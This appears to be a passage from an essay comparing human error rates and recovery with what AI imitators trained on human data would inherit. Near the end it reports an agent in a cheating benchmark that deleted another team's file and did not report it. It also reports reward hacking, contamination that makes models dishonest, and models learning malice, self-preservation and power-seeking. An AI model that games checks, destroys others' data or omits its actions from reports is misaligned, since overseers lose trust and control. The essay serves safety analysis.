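Staff at German nuclear plants chose the wrong one of several similar controls about once in 1,100 operations. Disasters are much rarer. In 2025 Americans drove about 91 million miles for every road death, based on the rate in *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026), a report from the transport research group TRIP. Nobody knows how many small decisions drivers make over that distance, but far fewer than one in a thousand of them kills someone.

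So most errors must be harmless, and the reason matters for imitation. If people are very careful whenever a life is at stake, a good imitator should be careful at the same moments. But if something outside the person keeps the errors from causing harm, the imitator may not have that protection.

### One fatal decision in ten billion

*Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, is a well-known defence of the view that humans are careful. In it, alyssavance argued that AI had progressed faster with language and images than with driving because researchers mostly test AI on its average performance, whereas a self-driving car has to match people on how rarely they fail disastrously.

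The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is about one fatal decision in 10 billion. For comparison, the post cites text generators from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, that at the time failed about 3 times in 100,000, a rate 300,000 times as high.

The same method gives similar results for other activities.

| Activity | Bad outcomes | Opportunities | Rate |
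|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1 death per 100 million miles | 100 decisions per mile (assumed) | 1 in 10 billion |
| Serving customers at McDonald's | 10 racist outbursts a year (assumed from one news story) | 70 million customers a day | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| Commercial flying | A handful of fatal crashes a year | 40 million flights a year, 100 chances to crash in each (assumed) | 1 in 1 billion |
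| Military shooting | 10 accidental deaths a year | 1 billion rounds a year | 1 in 100 million |
| Cosmetic surgery | 1 death per 300,000 operations | 200 chances to kill per operation (assumed) | 1 in 60 million |
| Civilian shooting | 500 accidental deaths a year | 10 billion rounds a year | 1 in 20 million |

Some of the percentages in alyssavance's post differ by a factor of ten from the ratios and counts it gives. The numbers are meant as rough estimates, and alyssavance expects people to outperform machines by many orders of magnitude however the comparison is calculated.

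The assumed numbers account for much of how low these estimates are. Without them, the rates are 1 in 100 million per mile of driving, about 1 in 10 million per flight and 1 in 300,000 per cosmetic operation. These rates are still low, but the one for cosmetic operations is only about 300 times lower than the rate at which people press the wrong button, and an operation involves many actions.

### How many decisions are critical

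ArthurB, commenting on the post, objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions per mile. They make many decisions, but they can put most of the wrong ones right with the next. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the lane steers back. If only some decisions are critical, the sum becomes

fatal errors per critical decision = deaths per mile ÷ critical decisions per mile.

With one critical decision per mile, the rate is 1 in 100 million. With one every hundred miles, it is 1 in a million. The driving is the same in both cases, but the second rate is 10,000 times the post's.

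Only an extremely low guess would remove the puzzle altogether. For drivers to get one critical decision in a thousand fatally wrong, they would have to face such a decision only once every 100,000 miles, or once in nearly seven years at 15,000 miles a year. That seems too rare. The post is therefore probably right that fatal errors are much rarer than slips at a control panel, but its figure of one in 10 billion depends almost entirely on the assumption of 100 decisions per mile.

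ArthurB also complained that the death rate includes people who drive drunk, tired or while texting, and that an attentive driver does far better. Another commenter, Douglas Knight, replied that the average is the right figure for anyone who plans to replace all drivers. For an imitator, the relevant rate depends on whose driving is in the records. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty about decisions. Even if impaired and distracted drivers caused nine in ten deaths while driving few of the miles, the others would be only about ten times safer than average.

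A third commenter, Bucky, suspected that the low death rate is partly a selection effect. People are reliable at the jobs they do because jobs they could not do reliably would not exist, or would be made less demanding. For example, no road system requires drivers to steer to within a centimetre at full speed.

### Near-crashes and crashes

Researchers have counted dangerous moments on the road by putting cameras and sensors in people's cars and letting them drive as usual. *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*, by Neale, Dingus and colleagues, describes one such study around Washington, DC, in which 241 people drove about 2 million miles in 12 to 13 months. The study defined a crash as any contact with another vehicle, an object, a person or an animal. A near-crash required a rapid, severe manoeuvre to avoid contact, and an incident required a milder one. Most of the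 crashes were minor. Virginia Tech's summary of the data, *100-car Naturalistic Driving Study tracks drivers for a year* (2005), includes bumps against kerbs and parking blocks among the 82 crashes, only 15 of which were reported to the police.

The right-hand column of the table scales these counts up to 91 million miles, the distance per death in 2025.

| Event | Count in about 2 million miles | Approximate number per road death |
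|---|---|---|
| Incident | 8,295 | 380,000 |
| Near-crash | 761 | 35,000 |
| Crash of any kind | 82 | 3,700 |
| Crash reported to the police | 15 | 680 |

The scaling is crude, because the drivers were younger than average, drove more than average and spent most of their time in city and suburban traffic, while the death rate is for the whole country two decades later. But even a several-fold error would not change the general conclusion that drivers have to dodge something hundreds of thousands of times for each death.

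These counts can also replace the guess about critical decisions with a measurement. If every crash and near-crash counts as a critical moment, drivers met one about every 2,400 miles, and about one such moment in 38,000 ends in a death. That rate is far higher than one in 10 billion, but the two figures measure different things. A near-crash is a situation that has already gone wrong, while the post's decisions include all the ones that kept the car out of trouble.

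How often a conflict ended in contact depended on its type. Drivers had 6,178 conflicts with the vehicle in front, and 15 of them (about one in 410) were crashes. Of the 263 conflicts that involved no other vehicle, 24 (one in 11) were crashes. Presumably this is because a driver who follows too closely still has a moment to brake, while one who takes a corner too tightly hits the kerb at once. Three quarters of the single-vehicle crashes were light touches or tyre strikes, so the errors that were hardest to correct mostly did little damage.

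Inattention contributed to 78 per cent of the crashes and 65 per cent of the near-crashes. Neale and colleagues count glances at the mirrors as inattention, because the car ahead can brake while a driver is properly checking a mirror. People look away from the road all the time, and a glance leads to a crash only when something else happens at the wrong moment. The percentages do not give the risk of a glance, because the analysis did not count all the glances.

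The ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies widely between studies. It was about nine to one in the 100-Car Study. *Crashing Left vs. Right* analyses data from a later and larger American study, in which 3,545 participants had 2,272 near-crashes and 1,465 crashes, or about one and a half to one. The later study counted a car as having crashed if even one tyre left the road, which may explain some of the difference. An analysis published by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, found near-crashes a useful stand-in for crashes in studies too small to record enough crashes. That is reasonable for comparing risks within one study, but the sixfold difference between studies makes near-crash counts a poor way to predict the number of crashes elsewhere.

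### The steps between an error and an accident

An error has to get through several stages before it hurts anyone. The person who made it may notice it and then correct it in time. Engineers call these two steps together recovery. If the person doesn't recover, a colleague or a machine may stop the consequences from spreading. Even if nothing stops them, there may be nobody there to be hurt.

Suppose that a worker at a fuel depot opens the wrong valve, so that fuel flows into a tank that is already full. Let e be the probability of opening the wrong valve, d the probability of noticing in time, c the probability that someone who has noticed manages to shut it, s the probability that the automatic cut-off fails, and h the probability that the spilled fuel catches fire. The probability of a fire each time the worker opens a valve is

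e × (1 − dc) × s × h.

Take e as one in a thousand. If the worker notices 95 per cent of these errors and corrects 95 per cent of those, about one in ten gets through. If the cut-off fails one time in a hundred and a spill ignites one time in ten, the result is

10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻² × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁷,

or one fire in 10 million valve openings. The values after the first are invented, but none of them is extraordinary. Nobody in this depot is reliable to one part in 10 million. An observer who counted only fires, however, might conclude that the worker was.

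Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one accounts for the failures before it. Suppose the gauge the worker watches and the automatic cut-off both depend on one level sensor, which sticks one time in a hundred. When it sticks, the worker sees nothing wrong and the cut-off does nothing. Recovery and the cut-off then fail together in at least one case in a hundred, instead of the one in a thousand calculated earlier, so fires become at least ten times as frequent.

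A failure of this kind happened in March 1990 at the Catawba nuclear plant in South Carolina, when operators were raising the pressure in the reactor's cooling system after refuelling. According to Xing and colleagues, the operators were closely watching three pressure indicators for the first sign of a rise. But all three were still cut off from the system after welding work, and the operators overpressurised it. A single omission had disabled all three indicators, so they gave no more protection than one would have.

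### How often people catch their errors

Measured recovery rates range from almost zero to almost 100%. The evidence is thin, and Xing and colleagues call the modelling of recovery underdeveloped and say that no method explicitly calculates the probability that recovery will fail.

The lowest overall recovery rate for professionals comes from the Halden simulator, where five crews of licensed American operators went through three difficult emergencies. They made 65 errors and recovered from 13, or 20 per cent. They recovered more often from errors in detecting signals (2 of 5) and carrying out actions (5 of 18) than from errors in decisions (4 of 25) and in understanding the situation (1 of 17). These four categories add up to 12 recoveries, one short of the total. When crews began to recover, they did so between 2 and 35 minutes after the error.

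It makes sense that misunderstandings were the hardest errors to correct. An operator who presses the wrong button usually sees a wrong result, but one who has misdiagnosed the fault may interpret each new signal to fit that diagnosis. The 20 per cent figure is probably too low for ordinary work, because the emergencies involved several faults at once, the procedures fitted them badly in places, and the crews were working in an unfamiliar control room. It is also unclear how many of the other 52 errors anyone could have corrected.

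In a second experiment, 48 nuclear engineering students carried out emergency procedures on a computerised control panel, without supervision or time pressure. They recovered 93 per cent of the time after opening the wrong screen, 80 per cent after confusing one mode of the controls with another, 50 per cent after selecting the wrong device, and about 5 per cent after skipping an operation. Students could see the wrong screen in front of them, but a skipped operation left nothing to see, and without a supervisor they had little reason to go back. Licensed operators might have made better use of the cues.

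Figures from simulator retraining fall between these. Crews took wrong actions at a rate of 4 × 10⁻³ and left wrong actions uncorrected at a rate of 2 × 10⁻³, so they caught about half. (The same source's figures for omissions are puzzling, because the rate of uncorrected omissions is higher than the rate of all omissions.)

Maintenance errors can stay hidden for much longer. In 17 such events at nuclear plants, scheduled tests revealed the error in nine, and people found three more by chance. Plants discovered the other five when they needed the equipment and it did not work. Xing and colleagues give the recovery rate as 9 in 17 in one place and 12 in 17 in another, apparently because the second figure includes the errors found by chance. Analysts chose these events because they could disable several pieces of equipment at once, so they do not show what happens to maintenance errors in general.

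In one case, staff testing for leaks shut the valves in all three lines that would carry emergency cooling water to the reactor. Because the procedure did not tell anyone to restore them, the valves were still shut and their power supplies disconnected after the test. Operators found the problem the next day when they checked the lines under a different procedure. Xing and colleagues think these operators were probably not the people who had done the test, and so did not share whatever assumption had led to the error. If the original team had checked its own work, it might well have missed the valves again.

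At 20 per cent recovery, the depot in the example would have a fire about once in 1.2 million openings, and at 93 per cent about once in 14 million. Across these recovery rates, the frequency of fires varies by a factor of about twelve. Most of the reduction from one in a thousand to one in 10 million therefore has to come from the later steps, the cut-off and the chance that nothing ignites.

### Protection from roads, machines and other people

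Several of alyssavance's commenters made this point about driving. RedMan credited the low death rate partly to road and vehicle engineers, who have spent a century making crashes easier to avoid and survive. romeostevensit said that drivers in tests steered more precisely with joysticks than with steering wheels but crashed more, because a joystick makes it easy to give an extreme input by accident. If so, the wheel prevents an error that drivers would otherwise make.

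Whether a driving error is fatal seems to depend heavily on the vehicle. In 2024, according to TRIP, motorcyclists died at a rate of 28 per 100 million miles, and people in passenger cars at a rate of 0.78. Motorcyclists may differ from car drivers in age and in how they ride, so the protection a car gives may not explain the whole 36-fold difference. But motorcyclists share the road with car drivers and presumably misjudge bends and gaps much as they do, and the same misjudgement is far more likely to kill a motorcyclist.

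Medical care also affects the death rate. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles. It mentions a programme that equips ambulance crews to give blood before patients reach hospital, and cites research in which this cut deaths among patients with severe bleeding by 37 per cent. Carrying blood in ambulances can therefore make drivers' errors less deadly without making drivers more careful.

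The rate can also worsen quickly, so it isn't a fixed property of American drivers. It rose by about a fifth in one year, from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020, during the pandemic. Americans drove 11 per cent less in 2020 than in 2019, but road deaths rose by 7 per cent. The rate reached 1.38 in 2021 and fell to 1.10 in 2025.

In aviation, people often prevent problems from causing harm. Xing and colleagues tabulate a review of 686 events from the US accident investigators' database, covering about 125 million flights. The reviewers attributed 179 events to failures by pilots or air traffic controllers and 71 to ground services such as de-icing. In 270 others, the people involved prevented an undesired consequence. A count of human errors omits these rescues, and an airline that replaced its pilots would lose the rescues as well as the errors.

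### Deliberate harm

The estimates in the post *Humans are very reliable agents* mostly leave out deliberate harm. The commenter gwern objected that guns also look very safe in the post if one excludes suicides and homicides. Passengers die whether a pilot flies into a mountain on purpose or ice on the wings brings the plane down. alyssavance replied that intentional murder is more like misalignment, AI researchers' term for a system having the wrong goals, than like error.

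The reply included some rough base rates. Wikipedia listed eight pilot suicides on commercial flights in fifty years, some of them ambiguous, against perhaps a billion flights. That is one in 125 million flights, or roughly a twelfth of the fatal crash rate implied by the post's own numbers. For suicide in general, alyssavance started from the US rate of about 1 in 7,000 people a year, assumed a rate of 1 in 20,000 for "random" suicides, and counted every waking minute in which a person had the means as a decision. This gave a rate of one in 3 billion per decision. Another commenter, Steven Weiss, pointed out that people do not make this decision every minute. The figure of 100 decisions per mile has the same problem, and the rate per year is a much better measure.

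Sabotage is even harder to express as a rate, because there is no obvious way to count the opportunities for it. If a set of work records contains no sabotage, that shows only that sabotage was rare among the people recorded during that period.

Drunk driving is hard to place on either side of the dispute. The driver breaks the law on purpose but does not intend to crash, and the crash usually results from ordinary errors that alcohol makes more frequent. *Novel semi-quantitative risk model based on AHP*, an analysis of fatal US crashes in 2019, lists driving under the influence under the driver's state, and errors of recognition, decision and performance under the driver's behaviour. A safety engineer would call the decision to drive drunk a violation and a missed red light an error. Both contribute to the death rate of 1.10.

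Whether to count murder and suicide depends on the purpose. Leaving them out, as alyssavance does, is right for measuring how steady human attention is. But an estimate of what a system trained on human behaviour might do should include them, because training copies malice as readily as clumsiness.

Another reason to count deliberate harm separately is that recovery does not work on it. A worker who opens the wrong valve by accident will try to shut it, but one who opens it on purpose will not, and may disable the cut-off first. In the depot example, workers open the wrong valve by accident one time in 1,000 and start a fire that way one time in 10 million. If a worker opened it to commit arson one time in 10 million, and always succeeded, arson would cause as many fires as error, even though deliberate openings were 10,000 times rarer than accidental ones. Better safeguards against error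 would then make arson the cause of a larger share of the remaining fires.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the corresponding argument about AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They expect a system trained to continue human text to learn malicious behaviour along with language and reasoning, because the people it learns from are not always benign. They also expect it to pick up common human aims such as self-preservation and the pursuit of power, because those people have goals. They consider this especially worrying if the system is more capable than the people it learned from and can act faster and on a larger scale.

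Bengio and colleagues argue that a language model learns to continue the writing of every kind of person in its training data, and that the text it is given determines which kind it imitates. Suppose that one writer in 10,000 is malicious. The model's average output may be malicious about that often, but after an opening that only a malicious person would have written, the rate could be close to one. Developers try to steer models towards benevolent characters but, as the researchers note, cannot foresee every context, and users have found inputs that undo the steering. The rarity of malicious writers is therefore limited reassurance to anyone who does not control the inputs.

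This seems to conflict with Cohen and Hutter's argument that a system which took control of humanity would be a poor imitation of a person. Cohen co-wrote both papers. The two arguments can both hold if the imitator has about the same powers as a person, but they conflict if it has more. Nobody has ever taken over the world, but we cannot infer from this how many people would have done so if they could have run thousands of copies of themselves. Perhaps very few would have accepted human extinction, but people have often committed lesser abuses of power.

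### What carries over to an imitator

An imitator that makes an error exactly as often as people do can still have a much higher accident rate. Suppose an imitator in the fuel depot opens the wrong valve once in a thousand times, as the worker did. If it also notices and corrects its errors as the worker did, and the cut-off is still there, it will cause one fire in 10 million openings. If it never corrects them, it will cause one in a million, and if its owners then move it to a depot with no cut-off, one in 10,000. It copies the worker's choice of valve equally well in all three cases. Whether imitators also learn to recover from errors as people do is a separate question about training, and the safeguards are not in the training data.

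JBlack, a commenter on alyssavance's post, argued that it does not matter whether human reliability is innate. If people are reliable only within a framework of training and procedures, and a machine cannot use that framework, people are still the more reliable choice. This seems right as advice to an employer. It also means the employer cannot expect the human accident rate from a machine just because it acts like a human.

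Imitation has one advantage over other ways of building a machine. Another commenter, dadadarren, observed that everyday jobs have evolved around the mistakes people make. Designers give similar switches different colours because people confuse them, and a second person checks the valves because the first may forget. If an imitator makes human mistakes, they are the ones these arrangements exist to catch. A system that fails in its own ways, like the copied reactor controllers that broke a limit their demonstrator never broke, may make mistakes no one has prepared for. An imitator's owners can also add protections people would not put up with, such as a compulsory delay before every valve movement.

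Errors are harder to catch when a system works quickly. The Halden crews took at least two minutes to begin recovering from an error, and the check that found the closed cooling valves came a day after the test. If a system finishes in one minute a procedure that takes a crew an hour, its human colleagues have one minute to notice that something is wrong. Any reduction in the human accident rate that came from colleagues having time to intervene will not carry over to the system unless somebody deliberately slows it down.

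The last term in the chain, the chance that an uncorrected error hurts someone, depends on what the system controls. A hospital clerk who types a wrong dose into one patient's record endangers that patient, and a pharmacist who knows the usual dose may query it. A system that maintains the hospital's table of usual doses could make the same typing error, at the same rate per entry, and change the dose for everyone who takes the drug. The pharmacist might then miss the error, because the table used to check prescriptions would also be wrong.

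## What a trained imitator does with rare errors

The fuel depot example assumed that the imitator opened the wrong valve exactly as often as the worker. A real imitator has to learn its probabilities from a limited number of records, so it can match people closely on slips they make every week and still be far off on dangerous actions they almost never take. After its first error, it may also behave quite unlike a person who has just made one.

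### How training treats a rare action

Researchers call the penalty from the substation example log loss. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that minimising it amounts to estimating the probability of every sequence of situations and actions that the demonstrator might produce, whether or not the demonstrator acts well. With unlimited records and a model flexible enough to represent the demonstrator, the estimate becomes exact. The imitator then makes each error as often as people do in the same circumstances, and corrects it as often too if the records include the corrections.

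Real records are limited, and log loss has little grip on rare actions. Suppose that operators disable an alarm for no good reason once in a million orders, and that the imitator would do it once in a thousand. If p is the human probability and q the imitator's, the imitator's average penalty exceeds that of a perfect copy by

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which comes to 0.00099 nats per order. (This is a KL divergence that averages over what the operators do, whereas the one in the first section averages over what the system does.) For comparison, each time an operator picks at random between two equally good ways of wording a log entry, even a perfect imitator pays 0.69 nats, about 700 times as much. A thousandfold error about the alarm would be almost invisible in the total.

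For a more common error, the same excess penalty of 0.00099 nats allows much less exaggeration. If operators close the wrong breaker once in a thousand orders, an imitator with that penalty could close it about three times as often as they do. Log loss also penalises excess less than shortfall. An imitator that gave a probability of one in a million to something people did once in a thousand times would incur an extra 0.0059 nats, six times the penalty for giving a probability of one in a thousand to something they did once in a million times.

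More records help only if they cover the relevant situation. Suppose operators received a particular order a hundred times and never disabled the alarm. Those records are 90 per cent as probable under a model that gives disabling it a one-in-a-thousand chance as under a model that gives it no chance, so they barely help to tell the two models apart. It takes about 3,000 such records for them to be 20 times less probable under the first model than under the second, and about 3 million if the first model's figure is one in a million. Few situations recur that often, so the imitator has to extrapolate from other orders, and the probability it arrives at depends on how its network happens to generalise.

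The proved limits leave similar room. Foster and colleagues consider a list of M candidate models, one of which matches the demonstrator exactly, and n recorded runs of the task. They bound the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, by 2 ln(M/δ)/n, where δ is the chance that the bound fails. It follows that an event with probability p in a run by the demonstrator has a probability in a run by the imitator of at most

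(√p + √(2 ln(M/δ)/n))².

Suppose people cause an event once in a million runs, and an imitator is chosen from a million candidate models using 10,000 recorded runs. If we accept a 1 per cent chance that the calculated limit is wrong, the imitator could cause the event nearly 4 times in a thousand runs. Lowering that limit to 4 in a million would take about 37 million recorded runs. A neural network has vastly more than a million possible settings, so a limit calculated this way for a real system would usually be even weaker, though the imitator may do far better than the limit.

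The human rate is therefore a reasonable first guess for how often a good imitator will make ordinary slips. It is a poor guess for actions that people take one time in a million, because the imitator's approximation error can easily be larger than that rate. In an extreme case, the copied reactor controllers broke a limit that their demonstrator never broke.

There is direct evidence that language models also reproduce people's slips. In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse and colleagues tested Codex, an early program-writing model from OpenAI, on places where programmers had made a one-line mistake and later fixed it. Codex wrote the known mistake up to twice as often as the known fix. The test covered only places where people had made mistakes, so the ratio doesn't measure Codex's overall error rate. It does suggest that a model can be least reliable where its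 demonstrators were least reliable.

### How deviations add up

So far each order has been independent of the others, but most work is a sequence of steps. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that standard machine learning assumes a system's actions don't affect the situations it will meet. An imitator violates this assumption because its actions affect what it sees next. Careful drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain little about how to steer back from the edge. An imitator that drifts too far then has to act in a situation it knows almost nothing about, and may drift further.

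Let ε be the probability, at each step, that the imitator departs from what the demonstrator would do while the situation is still familiar. In the worst case it is lost after the first departure and errs at every remaining step. Over T steps, the expected number of errors is then about

ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

If ε is one in a thousand, an imitator that got back on course immediately would make an average of 0.1 errors in a hundred steps, while one that never got back would make about five. Ross and Bagnell proved an upper limit on errors that grows with T², and found a three-state environment in which errors grow that fast.

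How bad this is in practice depends largely on whether a wrong action can be undone. Foster and colleagues define a recoverability parameter, μ, as the most reward that a single wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. μ is small if a worker who opens the wrong valve can still shut it in time, and large if the wrong action starts a fire that the demonstrator can't put out.

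When μ is small, one way to avoid quadratic growth is to let the learner practise with the demonstrator available. Ross and Bagnell proposed two methods in which the demonstrator controls the system at first and the learner gradually takes over across several rounds. Both methods gave better results than plain imitation on a racing game with a human expert and on Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert. A later method, DAgger, lets the learner act and records what the expert would have done in each situation the learner reaches. The learner then has examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, and the error count grows only in proportion to T. This takes a lot of the expert's time, and in a real fuel depot it would also require letting the learner make those mistakes.

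The quadratic formula treats ε as fixed, however long the task is. Foster and colleagues show that this is often too pessimistic. Most imitators apply one set of learned parameters at every step, so they learn more from a recording of a hundred steps than from a recording of ten. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, training with log loss limits the probability that the imitator departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run, and this limit does not rise with the length of the run. Roughly, ε falls in proportion to 1/T, so εT²/2 grows in proportion to T. If only final success matters, the limit on the probability of failure does not grow with T.

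Human demonstrators are less consistent, which makes imitation harder. Foster and colleagues prove that when a demonstrator acts partly at random, a task ten times as long requires, in the worst case, a hundred times as many recordings to keep the expected shortfall the same, compared with ten times as many for a consistent demonstrator. No method can beat this in general, even one that can consult the demonstrator during training. The difference depends on how much the random choices affect the outcome. Alternating between two equally good wordings adds no difficulty, but an occasional slip that ruins an hour's work adds a good deal. Rare human errors therefore make a demonstrator harder to imitate, in addition to making them a worse example to follow.

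Foster and colleagues also trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and of a player of the Atari game BeamRider, varying the length of the task. Relative to the rewards available, the imitators fell no further behind their demonstrators on longer tasks, and in the Atari game they did slightly better. The demonstrators were programs trained by trial and error, so these results are only weak evidence about imitators trained on human recordings. The theory also assumes that some setting of the model would match the demonstrator exactly. Foster and colleagues think the instabilities engineers see in practice are probably real effects that existing assumptions are too coarse to capture.

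Adding a safeguard can take an imitator into unfamiliar situations. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) studies a safety layer, a final stage that replaces any dangerous action with a safe one. If engineers add the layer after training, the gap between the imitator's behaviour and the demonstrator's can grow with the square of the task's length, because the layer steers the imitator into states from which it never learned to continue. If the layer is in place during training, the gap grows only linearly. The actions are safe in both cases, as far as the layer's analysis is correct, but an imitator that gets the layer after training may do its job much worse than before.

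Experiments with robot arms suggest roughly how many failures come from entering unfamiliar situations. In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) mapped the positions from which two kinds of robot controller, trained on human demonstrations, could see and recognise their goals. A second controller then nudged the arm back whenever it was about to leave that region. On a real arm, this raised one controller's success rate from 55–62 per cent to 85–87 per cent. In simulation, with a similar-looking object nearby, the same controller's success rate rose from about 50 to about 79 per cent.

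The nudges changed neither the demonstrations nor the trained controller, so at least the failures that disappeared came from the imitator, not from errors people made in the recordings. The exact percentages are unreliable, though. The second controller succeeded in 40 per cent of 60 simulated attempts in one batch and 70 per cent of 100 in another, under nominally the same conditions, and the batches on the real arm were smaller, with 20 to 50 attempts each.

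### Errors that lead to more errors

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, basing each piece on all the text so far, including its own output. Errors cluster in human documents because some authors are more careless than others. A model that has learned this will give further errors a higher probability once the text contains one.

Suppose that 99 per cent of programmers make an error in one line per thousand, and the other 1 per cent make an error in one line per ten. On average, 2 lines per thousand contain an error. If the first line of a program contains one, then by Bayes' rule the probability that its author is one of the careless programmers rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and the probability of an error in the next line rises to 5 per cent. If the first two lines both contain errors, the probability of an error in the third is almost 10 per cent.

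If the imitator were exact, this would do no extra harm, because its errors would cluster as people's do and be as frequent on average. But suppose approximation error adds an average of one slip per hundred lines. Then 63 per cent of hundred-line programs will contain at least one added slip, and each makes further errors more likely, because the model continues as if a careless person had written the program. Training on published text probably makes this worse. Authors tend to correct their mistakes before publishing, so the text contains many errors that nobody noticed but few examples of an author noticing one and going back to fix it.

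OpenAI reported this kind of effect in its 2021 paper on Codex. When the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it was capable of, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. The difference in code quality between buggy and bug-free prompts was wider in larger versions of the model. One would expect this if larger models are better at inferring what sort of programmer wrote the code in the prompt.

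*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated this effect from other reasons why models get worse during long tasks. Each model was given a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. The models in the main test had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and answered without written reasoning. Even the best of them had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

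If errors were independent, a model that gets each step right with probability p would have an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. At 99 per cent accuracy, that is 69 steps. But Sinha and colleagues found that the models' accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct whenever the model added the right number to its previous total, including when that total was wrong.

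Longer text is harder for a model to handle whatever it contains. To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, from none upwards, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct record, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, which must be due to length. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy fell further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a fully correct record, so length was no longer a problem for them, but they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers rose.

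"Thinking" models did not show the effect. They write out intermediate reasoning before answering and have had reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results instead of supplying examples to copy. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model more to get the task right and less to continue a text in the most likely way. Another possible reason is that the models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their previous answers.

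The model also made fewer errors when it could see only the most recent turns, though this works only if the task does not depend on anything earlier. When asked to check their previous total before continuing, some models improved at first, then ran out of room because the checks took up so much text. Others made arithmetic errors in the checks.

To see whether something similar happens in realistic work, Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs that other researchers had annotated. In their judgement, earlier errors leading to further ones appeared to cause about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 per cent on ALFWorld, a simulated household. In one of the shopping runs, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures are much weaker evidence than the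 controlled experiment, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it lacks what it needs to avoid it. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that judging the steps is subjective.

They contrast the models with people, who usually get better at a task as they repeat it. That contrast is fair for adding up numbers but less clear for diagnosis, since the Halden crews hardly ever recovered from a misunderstanding. For safety, the difference probably matters most in simple slips. A person who has just misread one number has little reason to misread the next, but in a model run without thinking, one misreading makes another more likely.

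### A small share of bad demonstrations

In the example with two kinds of programmer, the careless 1 per cent make half of all the errors. An exact imitator of the whole group would make 2 errors per thousand lines, twice as many as an imitator of the careful majority. If developers could find the careless programmers' work and filter it out, they would halve the error rate by removing only one file in a hundred.

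This calculation assumes that the imitator keeps different people apart and copies each in proportion to their share of the data, but trained models do not always do so. In recent tests, contaminating 1 to 5 per cent of the training data was enough to make language models dishonest on subjects outside the contaminated material. An exact imitator would have been dishonest only on the contaminated subject, and only in proportion to the contamination.

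Log loss does not prevent this. It is computed only on the recorded situations, so two models that behave identically in those situations receive the same penalty, even if one is honest everywhere else and the other is not. Which model training produces depends on which is easier for the network to learn. Giving false answers in general may be easier to learn than giving them on only one subject. The share of bad records is therefore not a reliable upper limit on how often the imitator will behave badly in situations the records do not cover.

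The effect also depends on whether the bad demonstrations are mistakes or violations. If a few depot workers sometimes forget to disconnect a hose, a model that generalises from their records might omit other final steps. If a few workers falsify their inspection sheets, it might learn that records in general need not be true. The second lesson is more dangerous because other people use the records to catch errors. The share of bad records could be 1 per cent in both cases, so it would not show which lesson the model had learned.

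Dangerous events are rare in recordings of physical work, and imitators trained on these recordings may produce more of them. Geiger and Straehle cite earlier research in which pure imitation of drivers led to unrealistically high collision rates. They also note that a safety layer that rules out collisions makes a traffic simulation less realistic if the real drivers sometimes collided. A model has to reproduce errors at the right frequency to predict what drivers will do, but those errors are unwanted in a system meant to replace the drivers.

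### How far today's models are imitators

A language model starts out as a strict imitator. Its first stage of training minimises log loss on an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, which Foster and colleagues treat as large-scale behaviour cloning. Developers then train it further. A few years ago they did this largely with more human examples. Now much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely, even if no person has ever taken them.

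This can make a model much more reliable than any imitator of people would be. When Sinha and colleagues asked large models to add up several numbers from the dictionary in a single answer, those that had to answer without thinking could add no more than about six. With thinking, OpenAI's GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent and the models never corrected any, GPT-5 made about one error per 10,000 steps and Gemini about 19. One in 10,000 is also the NRC's lowest figure for people carrying out simple actions. These models are from 2025, and newer ones are considerably stronger.

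Reinforcement learning also produces failures with no direct human source. The score is another proxy goal, so training also rewards cheating that raises it. Engineers call this reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched by the startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

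| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
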